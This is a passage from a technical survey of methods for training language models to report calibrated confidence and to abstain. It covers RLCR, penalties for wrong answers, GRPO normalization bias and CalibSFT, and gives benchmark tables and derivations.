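Calibration also depends on what counts as a right answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, tested the published RLCR model on HotpotQA with another language model as the judge. The judge accepted 86.1% of the model's answers, while exact matching had accepted 62.1%. A model trained to report its chance of an exact match will look underconfident to a user who accepts any correct wording.

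### Mathematics, and a warm-up that misfired

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, which a program could check reliably. Averaged over Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, while ECE fell from 0.26 with the correctness reward to 0.10 with RLCR. Both separate classifiers also reached an ECE of 0.10, and their AUROC was 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, so a second model was better at spotting errors on familiar mathematics. However, using a second model roughly doubles the computation needed to run the system.

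The uncertainty analyses that RLCR produced on mathematics were generic and rarely referred to a particular step. To improve them, the team fine-tuned the base model before RLCR on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. With this warm-up, RLCR matched the classifiers' AUROC of 0.78 and had an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on five held-out datasets was 43.8%, down from 50.9% without the warm-up.

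The team read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. This had made it look as though the model had lost much of its knowledge. They added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers there, and accuracy recovered to 49.8%. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21, still slightly better than the 0.25 of RLCR without the warm-up.

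### The reward did more than the written doubt

RLCR changes the reward and has the model write about its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis to separate the two effects.

| Training reward | Written analysis at test time | HotpotQA ECE | Held-out ECE | Tokens on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
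| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness only | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness only | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its doubts helped only a little. The RLCR model kept most of its advantage without the discussion and used fewer than half as many tokens. But it had written analyses throughout training, so the test doesn't show how well it would have done if it had never written any.

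The team also checked whether the analyses contain information about whether an answer is correct. They trained some classifiers to predict correctness from RLCR outputs with the confidence number removed, and others to predict it from the outputs of the correctness-trained model, which include no analysis. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers given the analyses did better. At 7 billion, both kinds did about equally well, which suggests that a large enough classifier can find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

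Damani and colleagues also tried training confidence separately from the answer. They took the correctness-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, leaving the answer alone, as Rewarding Doubt does. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. The Brier loss of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant forecast. They suggest that the two rewards reinforce each other, or that a correctness-trained model is a poor starting point because its outputs have become too uniform. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Rewarding Doubt reached much higher AUROCs with other models and questions.

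### Votes weighted by confidence

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several responses and take the most frequent answer. With RLCR, each response's vote can instead count in proportion to its stated confidence. If two responses give Lyon with 90% confidence each and three give Paris with 40% each, Lyon wins by 1.8 to 1.2, although Paris has more votes.

Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting was more accurate than both plain majority voting and picking the most confident response. It also beat two methods that used the likelihood of the generated text instead of the stated confidence. None of these methods needs a separate reward model to judge the responses.

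Sampling can improve the confidence as well. The team held an answer fixed, had the model write several analyses of it, and averaged the resulting numbers. This lowered the Brier loss only modestly, because the numbers mostly agreed already. If a response's stated confidence varies randomly around a mean $\bar q$, its expected squared distance from the target $t$ is

$$(\bar q - t)^2 + \text{variance},$$

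and averaging removes only the variance. It can't correct a confidence that is consistently too high.

### Rival answers that add up to more than one

If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of the possible answers can't sum to more than 1. Damani and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence stays within this limit by sampling several responses to a question, averaging the confidence attached to each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than after training for correctness alone. The model could be quite sure of one answer in one response and of a contradictory answer in the next.

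The RLCR reward does not directly prevent this, because it grades each response separately. ECE can also miss the problem, because an answer that appears in one response out of fifty has little effect on ECE but counts as much as any other answer in the total.

One remedy is to make the model write all the candidates together. *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, by Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), trains a model to give three answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss. Where only one answer can be right, a format reward also requires the confidences to sum to at most 1. The team trained Qwen3-8B on a medical dataset, where several diagnoses could be right, and on HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs removed.

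On the diagnoses, the first-listed answer had an ECE of 0.01, about the same as with single-answer RLCR. On HotpotQA it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer version. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. It should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. The format rule allowed that and the Brier loss rewarded it, but the tendency remained after training.

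*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model output a probability distribution over the candidate answers instead of a single confidence. This gave better calibration and a higher AUROC without any training, and the paper also combines the format with RLCR.

### A separate confidence for the reasoning

A model can reach an answer through a doubtful argument and still state high confidence in it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore have the model state two confidences, $c_a$ in its answer and $c_r$ in its reasoning. Their reward is the RLCR reward for $c_a$ minus a penalty:

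$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

They trained three models on Big-Math with each reward and tested them on six mathematics datasets and six held-out ones.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy: correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC | Held-out ECE: correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
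| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

These runs confirm that RLCR greatly reduces miscalibration on unfamiliar questions. It also lowered accuracy somewhat here, though results on accuracy vary across studies. RL-ARC improved both calibration and accuracy on all three models.

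The combined reward is no longer proper, however. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best reports are

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}, \qquad c_r = p\,c_a.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 63% confidence. Since models are usually overconfident on new questions, a reward that favours understatement could lower ECE on those questions without making the models any better at predicting their errors.

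Lee and Lee's ablation on Qwen2.5-7B counts against that explanation. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the model can avoid the extra term by setting $c_r$ to zero, so its optimal answer confidence is still $p$. Yet held-out ECE was 0.15 with this penalty alone, 0.16 with both and 0.20 with neither. The gain must come from how the penalty affects training, perhaps because a model that writes a low number for its reasoning then writes a lower one for its answer. The model became less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC was 0.53 with this penalty alone and 0.54 without it.

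### A few round numbers

Rodriguez and Rohrbach measure coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of answers a user can accept by setting a confidence threshold if at most 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong. The published RLCR models had a coverage of 34.7% on HotpotQA and only 0.8% on mathematics.

These figures are low partly because the models use so few distinct confidence values. If a model writes "0.9" beside most of its answers and 7% of those are wrong, no threshold can separate the safer ones, and coverage at 5% risk drops to almost nothing. At 10% risk, coverage on HotpotQA was 87.5%. Damani and colleagues' histograms show RLCR confidences spread over much of the scale, but the bins are a tenth wide, and a few round values are enough to fill them.

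Rodriguez and Rohrbach propose CARE, a reward that compares answers to different questions. It pools at least 384 responses, finds the confidence threshold that would meet each of seven error limits, and rewards right answers above the thresholds and wrong answers below them. Two more terms reward the model for varying its confidence scores. Coverage at 5% risk rose to 42.4% on mathematics and 74.7% on HotpotQA.

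With the thresholds held fixed, the new reward isn't proper either, since its expected value is highest when the model states 1 for any answer more likely right than wrong and 0 for the rest. The terms for variety help counteract this, and without one of them, coverage on mathematics fell to 20.1%. After both models' confidences were rescaled on training data, RLCR still had the lower ECE on HotpotQA (0.019 against 0.080), while CARE had the higher AUROC.

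In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute the clustering to sampling confidence as text. Base models already tend to produce a handful of round numbers, and the variance term above pushes each response towards one of them. Their method, CREDO, instead computes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it by direct differentiation, much as ConfTuner does with its numbers. It had better accuracy and calibration than RLCR on mathematics and code. In *Scaling with Confidence* (2026), adding another accuracy term to RLCR slightly worsened both ECE and AUROC on two collections of exam questions, while a reward built around a confidence threshold improved calibration.

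## Error penalties and credit for abstaining, from September 2025

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but most tests and training rewards give it no reason to. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that this is why hallucinations persist after pretraining, and *Nature* published a revised version of their paper in April 2026. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p > 0$. For example, a random guess at an unknown birthday scores 1/365 on average.

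The correctness reward in reinforcement learning has the same flaw, as do most of the popular tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from well-known leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Results from two OpenAI models show how this distorts a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that only correct answers earn credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%.

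### How a penalty sets a threshold

The remedy is an old one from human exams, which is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds $t$ and otherwise abstain.

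| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving credit for abstaining can have the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores $t$, the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above $t$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods in a training reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable $r$ for an abstention. The threshold is then $(1+r)/2$, so raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5 moves it from 50% to 75%.

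### Telling models the penalty

No single penalty suits every question, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about an elevator's capacity. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tested it on four frontier models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, this check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. The table gives average scores per question.

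| Model | Accuracy | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four, and the consistency check helped further. (The check also raised scores when the stated penalty was zero, but there the team replaced it with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers.)

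The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that the share of a model's answers that were right was below the threshold. A calibrated model that followed the rule would score below zero only by bad luck, so the result is direct evidence of overconfidence.

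Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 somewhat older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, responded even less to stated penalties. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100) and asked them to maximize their expected score. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever chose "I don't know" under any penalty, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36% and a penalty of 100 justifies answering only above 99% confidence. The models abstained more often on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

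In one case, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out an ambiguity in a salary problem, cited the five-point penalty and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a wrong number anyway, so a failure to recognize uncertainty was evidently not what kept it from abstaining.

### How often models guess in 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of hard factual questions with a penalty of 1 for each error. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, on a scale from −100 to 100, when the benchmark launched in November 2025. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the new version dropped the questions that had become too easy.

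The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its accuracy and net score of 46 imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore leads by nine points with no penalty for errors, and Carbon leads by eight with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3 and the same answers, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

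### From thresholds to a scoring rule

A test with one threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above that threshold. At $t = 0.75$, a model with 76% confidence behaves the same as one with 99% confidence. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like the zero-one score for rain forecasts.

Many thresholds together can pin the confidence down. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$, and a program uses it to play a whole range of tests, answering where $t$ is below $c$ and abstaining elsewhere. If the test with threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

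$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Raising $c$ slightly enters the model in one more test, the one with threshold $c$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward therefore changes at the rate

$$w(c)\,\frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

With positive weight on every threshold, this is positive when $c < p$ and negative when $c > p$, so the best report is $c = p$ and the rule is strictly proper. A better answer also earns more in every test the model enters. Tan and colleagues prove both properties for any continuous positive weight whose first integral is finite.

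The weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives

$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

This is the RLCR reward, which Damani and colleagues built two months before Kalai and colleagues' paper by adding a Brier term to the correctness reward.

RLCR weights all thresholds equally once the tests are put on the same scale, even though three quarters of its weight, $2(1-t)$, falls on thresholds below one half. In the test at threshold $t$, a right answer scores $1/(1-t)$ points more than a wrong one, which is 2 points at a threshold of 0.5 and 10 points at 0.9. Multiplying by $2(1-t)$ makes this difference 2 points in every test.

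Putting all the weight at $t=0$ instead gives the plain correctness reward, which is why that reward never discourages a guess. The log score would need the weight $1/t$, whose integral from zero is infinite, which is also why no finite correctness reward works with the log score.

### Training on all thresholds at once

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried drawing a random threshold $t$ for each mathematics problem, stating it in the prompt and applying the matching penalty. The resulting model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too many questions at $t=0$, where refusing has no benefit, and still answered some at $t=1$.

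They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gave the RLCR formula. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The table uses a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
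| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Averaged threshold reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, not retrained | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, but its confidences were much better at separating its right solutions from its wrong ones. Using each model's accuracy as a constant forecast would have given a Brier loss of 0.24 for the small model and 0.22 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's confidences were barely better than a constant forecast.

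The critic is a second network that PPO already uses to predict the reward. It is trained to minimize squared error, so when the reward is correctness, its prediction is a probability of success trained with the Brier score. On these problems, that prediction was better calibrated than the confidence the model wrote out.

That advantage disappeared on SimpleQA, which is unlike the mathematics training data. The critic had a smoothed ECE of 0.67, against 0.46 for the stated confidence and 0.82 for the original model. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the trained model got only 6% of the questions right, and its smoothed ECE of 0.46 shows it was still badly overconfident.

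### Training one model for each penalty

In reinforced hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Ideally, the model answers only when its probability of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$, which stayed fixed throughout training.

Their most controlled experiment used logic puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B gave wrong answers about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With $\lambda=1$, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. With $\lambda=20$, it abstained on every puzzle.

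A medical version shows that such a collapse can be sensible. The model trained with $\lambda=5$ was right on 87.0% of the questions it answered, compared with 50.1% for the model trained with no penalty. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 90.9% confidence. None of the medical models was accurate enough to justify that much confidence, and the model trained with this penalty abstained on 99.6% of the questions.

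On competition mathematics, the team compared this method with an RLCR model they had trained themselves. For each penalty, they counted the RLCR model as abstaining when its stated confidence fell below the ideal threshold.

| Penalty | Threshold | Hesitation: right / wrong / abstained | RLCR: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1% | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1% | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3% |
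| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4% | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7% |

Reinforced hesitation did better than RLCR at every penalty above zero. At a penalty of 10, it led by 18.6 points per hundred questions. Part of that gap comes from RLCR stating its confidence in round numbers. Its results barely change between thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between them. Moving the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 removes 41% of all responses, which is what would happen if many of them gave a confidence of 0.9. The removed responses were right about 92% of the time, just often enough to be worth giving despite the penalty. Keeping the threshold at 0.83 would have reduced the gap to about 12 points.

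The comparison also sets five specialized models against one RLCR model that serves every penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single hesitation model and stated the penalty in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the specialists. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. Wu and colleagues had found the same problem with random thresholds. Both teams trained small models, so larger ones may learn to use a penalty stated in the prompt. For now, having the model state its confidence is the more practical way to cover many penalties with one model.

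### What the user gets

When a model abstains, the user doesn't have to judge a doubtful answer, but many doubtful answers are right. In the mathematics experiment, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 removed about 9 wrong answers and 26 right ones per hundred questions. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a student who can check the answers would rather see them.

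With a calibrated number, the student and a more cautious user can each apply their own threshold to the same response. Software can also turn the number into an abstention, but it can't recover the number from an abstention, because "I don't know" looks the same whether the model was 10% or 85% sure.

However, a stated confidence helps only users who act on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% confidence and have no calibration error. They argue that withholding the answer may be better for people who ignore such warnings. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary prompts, so a developer usually has to choose one for them.

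A model that abstains may still answer if asked again. When Mohamadi and colleagues kept asking the $\lambda=1$ puzzle model until it answered, up to 64 times, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Other failures also rose, from about 3% to 7%, so a user who retries after every abstention partly undoes the caution the model learned from the penalty.

In a long solution, replacing one doubtful step with "I don't know" can make the rest incoherent, so Wu and colleagues trained a model to write a confidence beside each step instead. The user can then keep the whole solution and see which step to check. The reward depended only on the lowest step confidence and whether the final answer was correct. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, the AUROC of the step confidences rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79 after.

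## Why a proper reward can still leave a model overconfident

The policy that maximizes RLCR's reward reports its confidence honestly, yet Qwen3-8B still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23 on HotpotQA after RLCR training. The theorem behind RLCR applies only to that policy, and training makes a limited number of small updates to a model that may start far from it.

When training stops short of the optimum, a model's calibration can depend on how heavily the reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence. Under the Brier score, a model with a 70% chance of being right lowers its expected reward by 0.04 whether it reports 0.9 or 0.5. Tan and colleagues also tested a proper reward that gives $c$ for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With this reward, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by only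 0.05. Both rewards have the same optimum, but trained models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalized less.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

Standard GRPO takes the difference between each reward and its group's average and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The division doesn't change which responses training favours when the reward is correctness, only how much each question counts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that it can reverse the direction of training when the reward is a scoring rule.

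Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a model forecasts 0.7 in half of its responses and 0.9 in the other half. The reward is the log score, and every response in the group is scored against the same outcome.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 0.55 | |
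| $A$ for 0.9, without division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| $A$ for 0.9, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the rare but heavy penalty for a miss outweighs the frequent small gains, and the model learns to give 0.9 less often. With the division, each miss counts exactly as much as each hit, and because hits are more common, the model learns to give 0.9 more often. The same arithmetic then favours 0.99 over 0.9. This also happens with the Brier score, because when a group is split evenly between two forecasts, the division preserves only the order of their rewards.

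For a larger mix of forecasts, let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and typical standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast $\hat p$ is approximately

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

If the forecasts cover the scale evenly, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal and the division does no harm. When the forecasts concentrate above one half, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for misses. The forecasts then become more extreme, and the gap between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ grows. Subtracting the mean without dividing does not cause this, because it only rescales the gradient, as Yuan also showed.

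Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". Their model was a simple table that chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. After training with standard GRPO, it forecast 0.99 for every category whose probability was above one half and 0.01 for every category whose probability was below.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a CRISPR screen, an experiment that turns down one gene at a time and measures the effect on cells. Given a gene and a pattern of cell activity, the model had to forecast whether turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The test genes were not in the training data. For comparison, they also trained the model with PPO and with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.

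| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half. The CRISPR figure for standard GRPO comes from late in training, after the model's validation score had started to fall, so stopping earlier would probably have given a better result. All these models were trained on the log score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec simulated the advantages and found a similar bias, but did not train a model.

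Damani and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation when they trained RLCR, so it can't explain the miscalibration that remained in their models. The bias from this division should take a different form in RLCR than in forecasting when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because the same standard deviation then divides the rewards for both. If all the responses give the same answer, the situation is the same as in forecasting. Three later papers that retrained RLCR for comparison, discussed below, give formulas for GRPO that include the division, so their versions may not match the original.

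### Confidences the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only if the model sometimes states it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and most of their wrong answers also had high confidence.

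Suppose the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns an average reward of $u_i$. If $J$ is the average over all values, the gradient for the logit of $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Average Brier rewards differ by at most 1, so the size of this gradient is at most $\pi_i$. If one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the sizes of all the gradients sum to at most $2\varepsilon$.

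For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right might state 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.6 in the rest. The gradient that raises the logit of 0.6 is then 0.0012, which is 1/25 of what it would be if the model stated the two values equally often. In 92% of groups of eight responses, all eight would say 0.95, so the rewards would provide no comparison between the two values. Training would still reach the right value eventually, but perhaps not in the 160 steps that Wang and colleagues used.

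Until then, the model pays for the gap. If it has probability $p$ of being right and states a value within $\delta$ of $p$ only a share $m$ of the time, its expected Brier loss is at least

$$p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m).$$

If $p = 0.6$ and every stated value is at least 0.3 away from it, the loss is at least 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an honest report.

After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its single-attempt accuracy (Pass@1) was 90.8% on MATH-500 and 51.8% on MinervaMath, a harder set. Accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

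During training with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE improved but AUROC fell from above 0.70 to below 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right average confidence without learning which answers were wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because RLCR raised the average AUROC on the eight mathematics test sets from 0.72 to 0.82.

### Teaching a wider range first

Their remedy, CalibSFT (September 2026), is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each training question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for its right responses and 0.3 for its wrong ones. Over all 50 responses the targets average 0.6, the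 same as the success rate, so they are calibrated for the question as a whole.

The model answered many questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the same number of examples, 349, for each of 100 target values. The model learns the confidence number from every response but learns the reasoning only from correct ones, so it isn't trained to repeat its own mistakes.

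The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics sets and eight sets of other questions. The training data were all mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

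Accuracy rose slightly when CalibSFT came before RLCR, from 65.3% to 67.2% on mathematics and from 44.0% to 45.7% on other tasks. Four other confidence-training methods also had better average calibration and discrimination when they started from CalibSFT.

Fine-tuning with CalibSFT alone was not enough to calibrate the model well. On GSM8K, where the original model got 94% of the questions right, it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. Evenly spread targets are a poor match for a set of easy questions. RLCR training afterward brought ECE back down to 0.03.

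These results fit the exploration argument, but they don't rule out other explanations. CalibSFT widens the range of confidences and also makes them more accurate, and either change could help. The comparison may also favour CalibSFT, because the RLCR runs discarded every group whose responses were all right or all wrong. RLCR alone therefore gave the model no training in stating low confidence on questions it always failed, while CalibSFT supplied such examples.

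### When accuracy and calibration pull apart

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so with a combined reward, the tokens of a good solution get less credit if the model writes a badly chosen confidence after them.

Ma and colleagues argue that there is also a conflict between the two goals themselves. For one question, let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 if not, and let $\phi(y)$ be its confidence. The model's accuracy $A$ is the average of $R$, and its mean confidence $C$ is the average of $\phi$. They assume that the model is overconfident ($C > A$), that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and that the calibration loss $\ell(C, A)$ rises with $C$ whenever $C > A$. The gradients for improving accuracy and calibration then satisfy

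$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0.$$

The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by how much it alters the distribution of responses. If the inner product is negative, a small step along one gradient worsens performance on the other goal.

Suppose a model gives a correct response with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong response with confidence 0.8 the other half. If it can change only how often it gives each response, it must give the wrong one more often to lower its mean confidence.

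However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it differentiates the calibration loss. In the example, giving the right response 60% of the time instead of 50% raises accuracy by 0.10 and mean confidence by only 0.01, so the gap between them narrows from 0.35 to 0.26. For the squared loss $(C-A)^2$, letting accuracy vary changes the inner product to

$$2(C-A)\,A(1-A)(1-g),$$

where $g$ is the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong responses. This is never negative for an overconfident model, so the conflict disappears.

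RLCR's Brier term also favours the right response here, with a loss of 0.01 against 0.64. But it can favour a wrong response when confidence is low. A right answer with confidence 0.3 has a Brier loss of 0.49, while a wrong one with confidence 0.2 has a loss of 0.04. The correctness reward of 1 outweighs this difference, but the Brier term still reduces the right answer's overall advantage.

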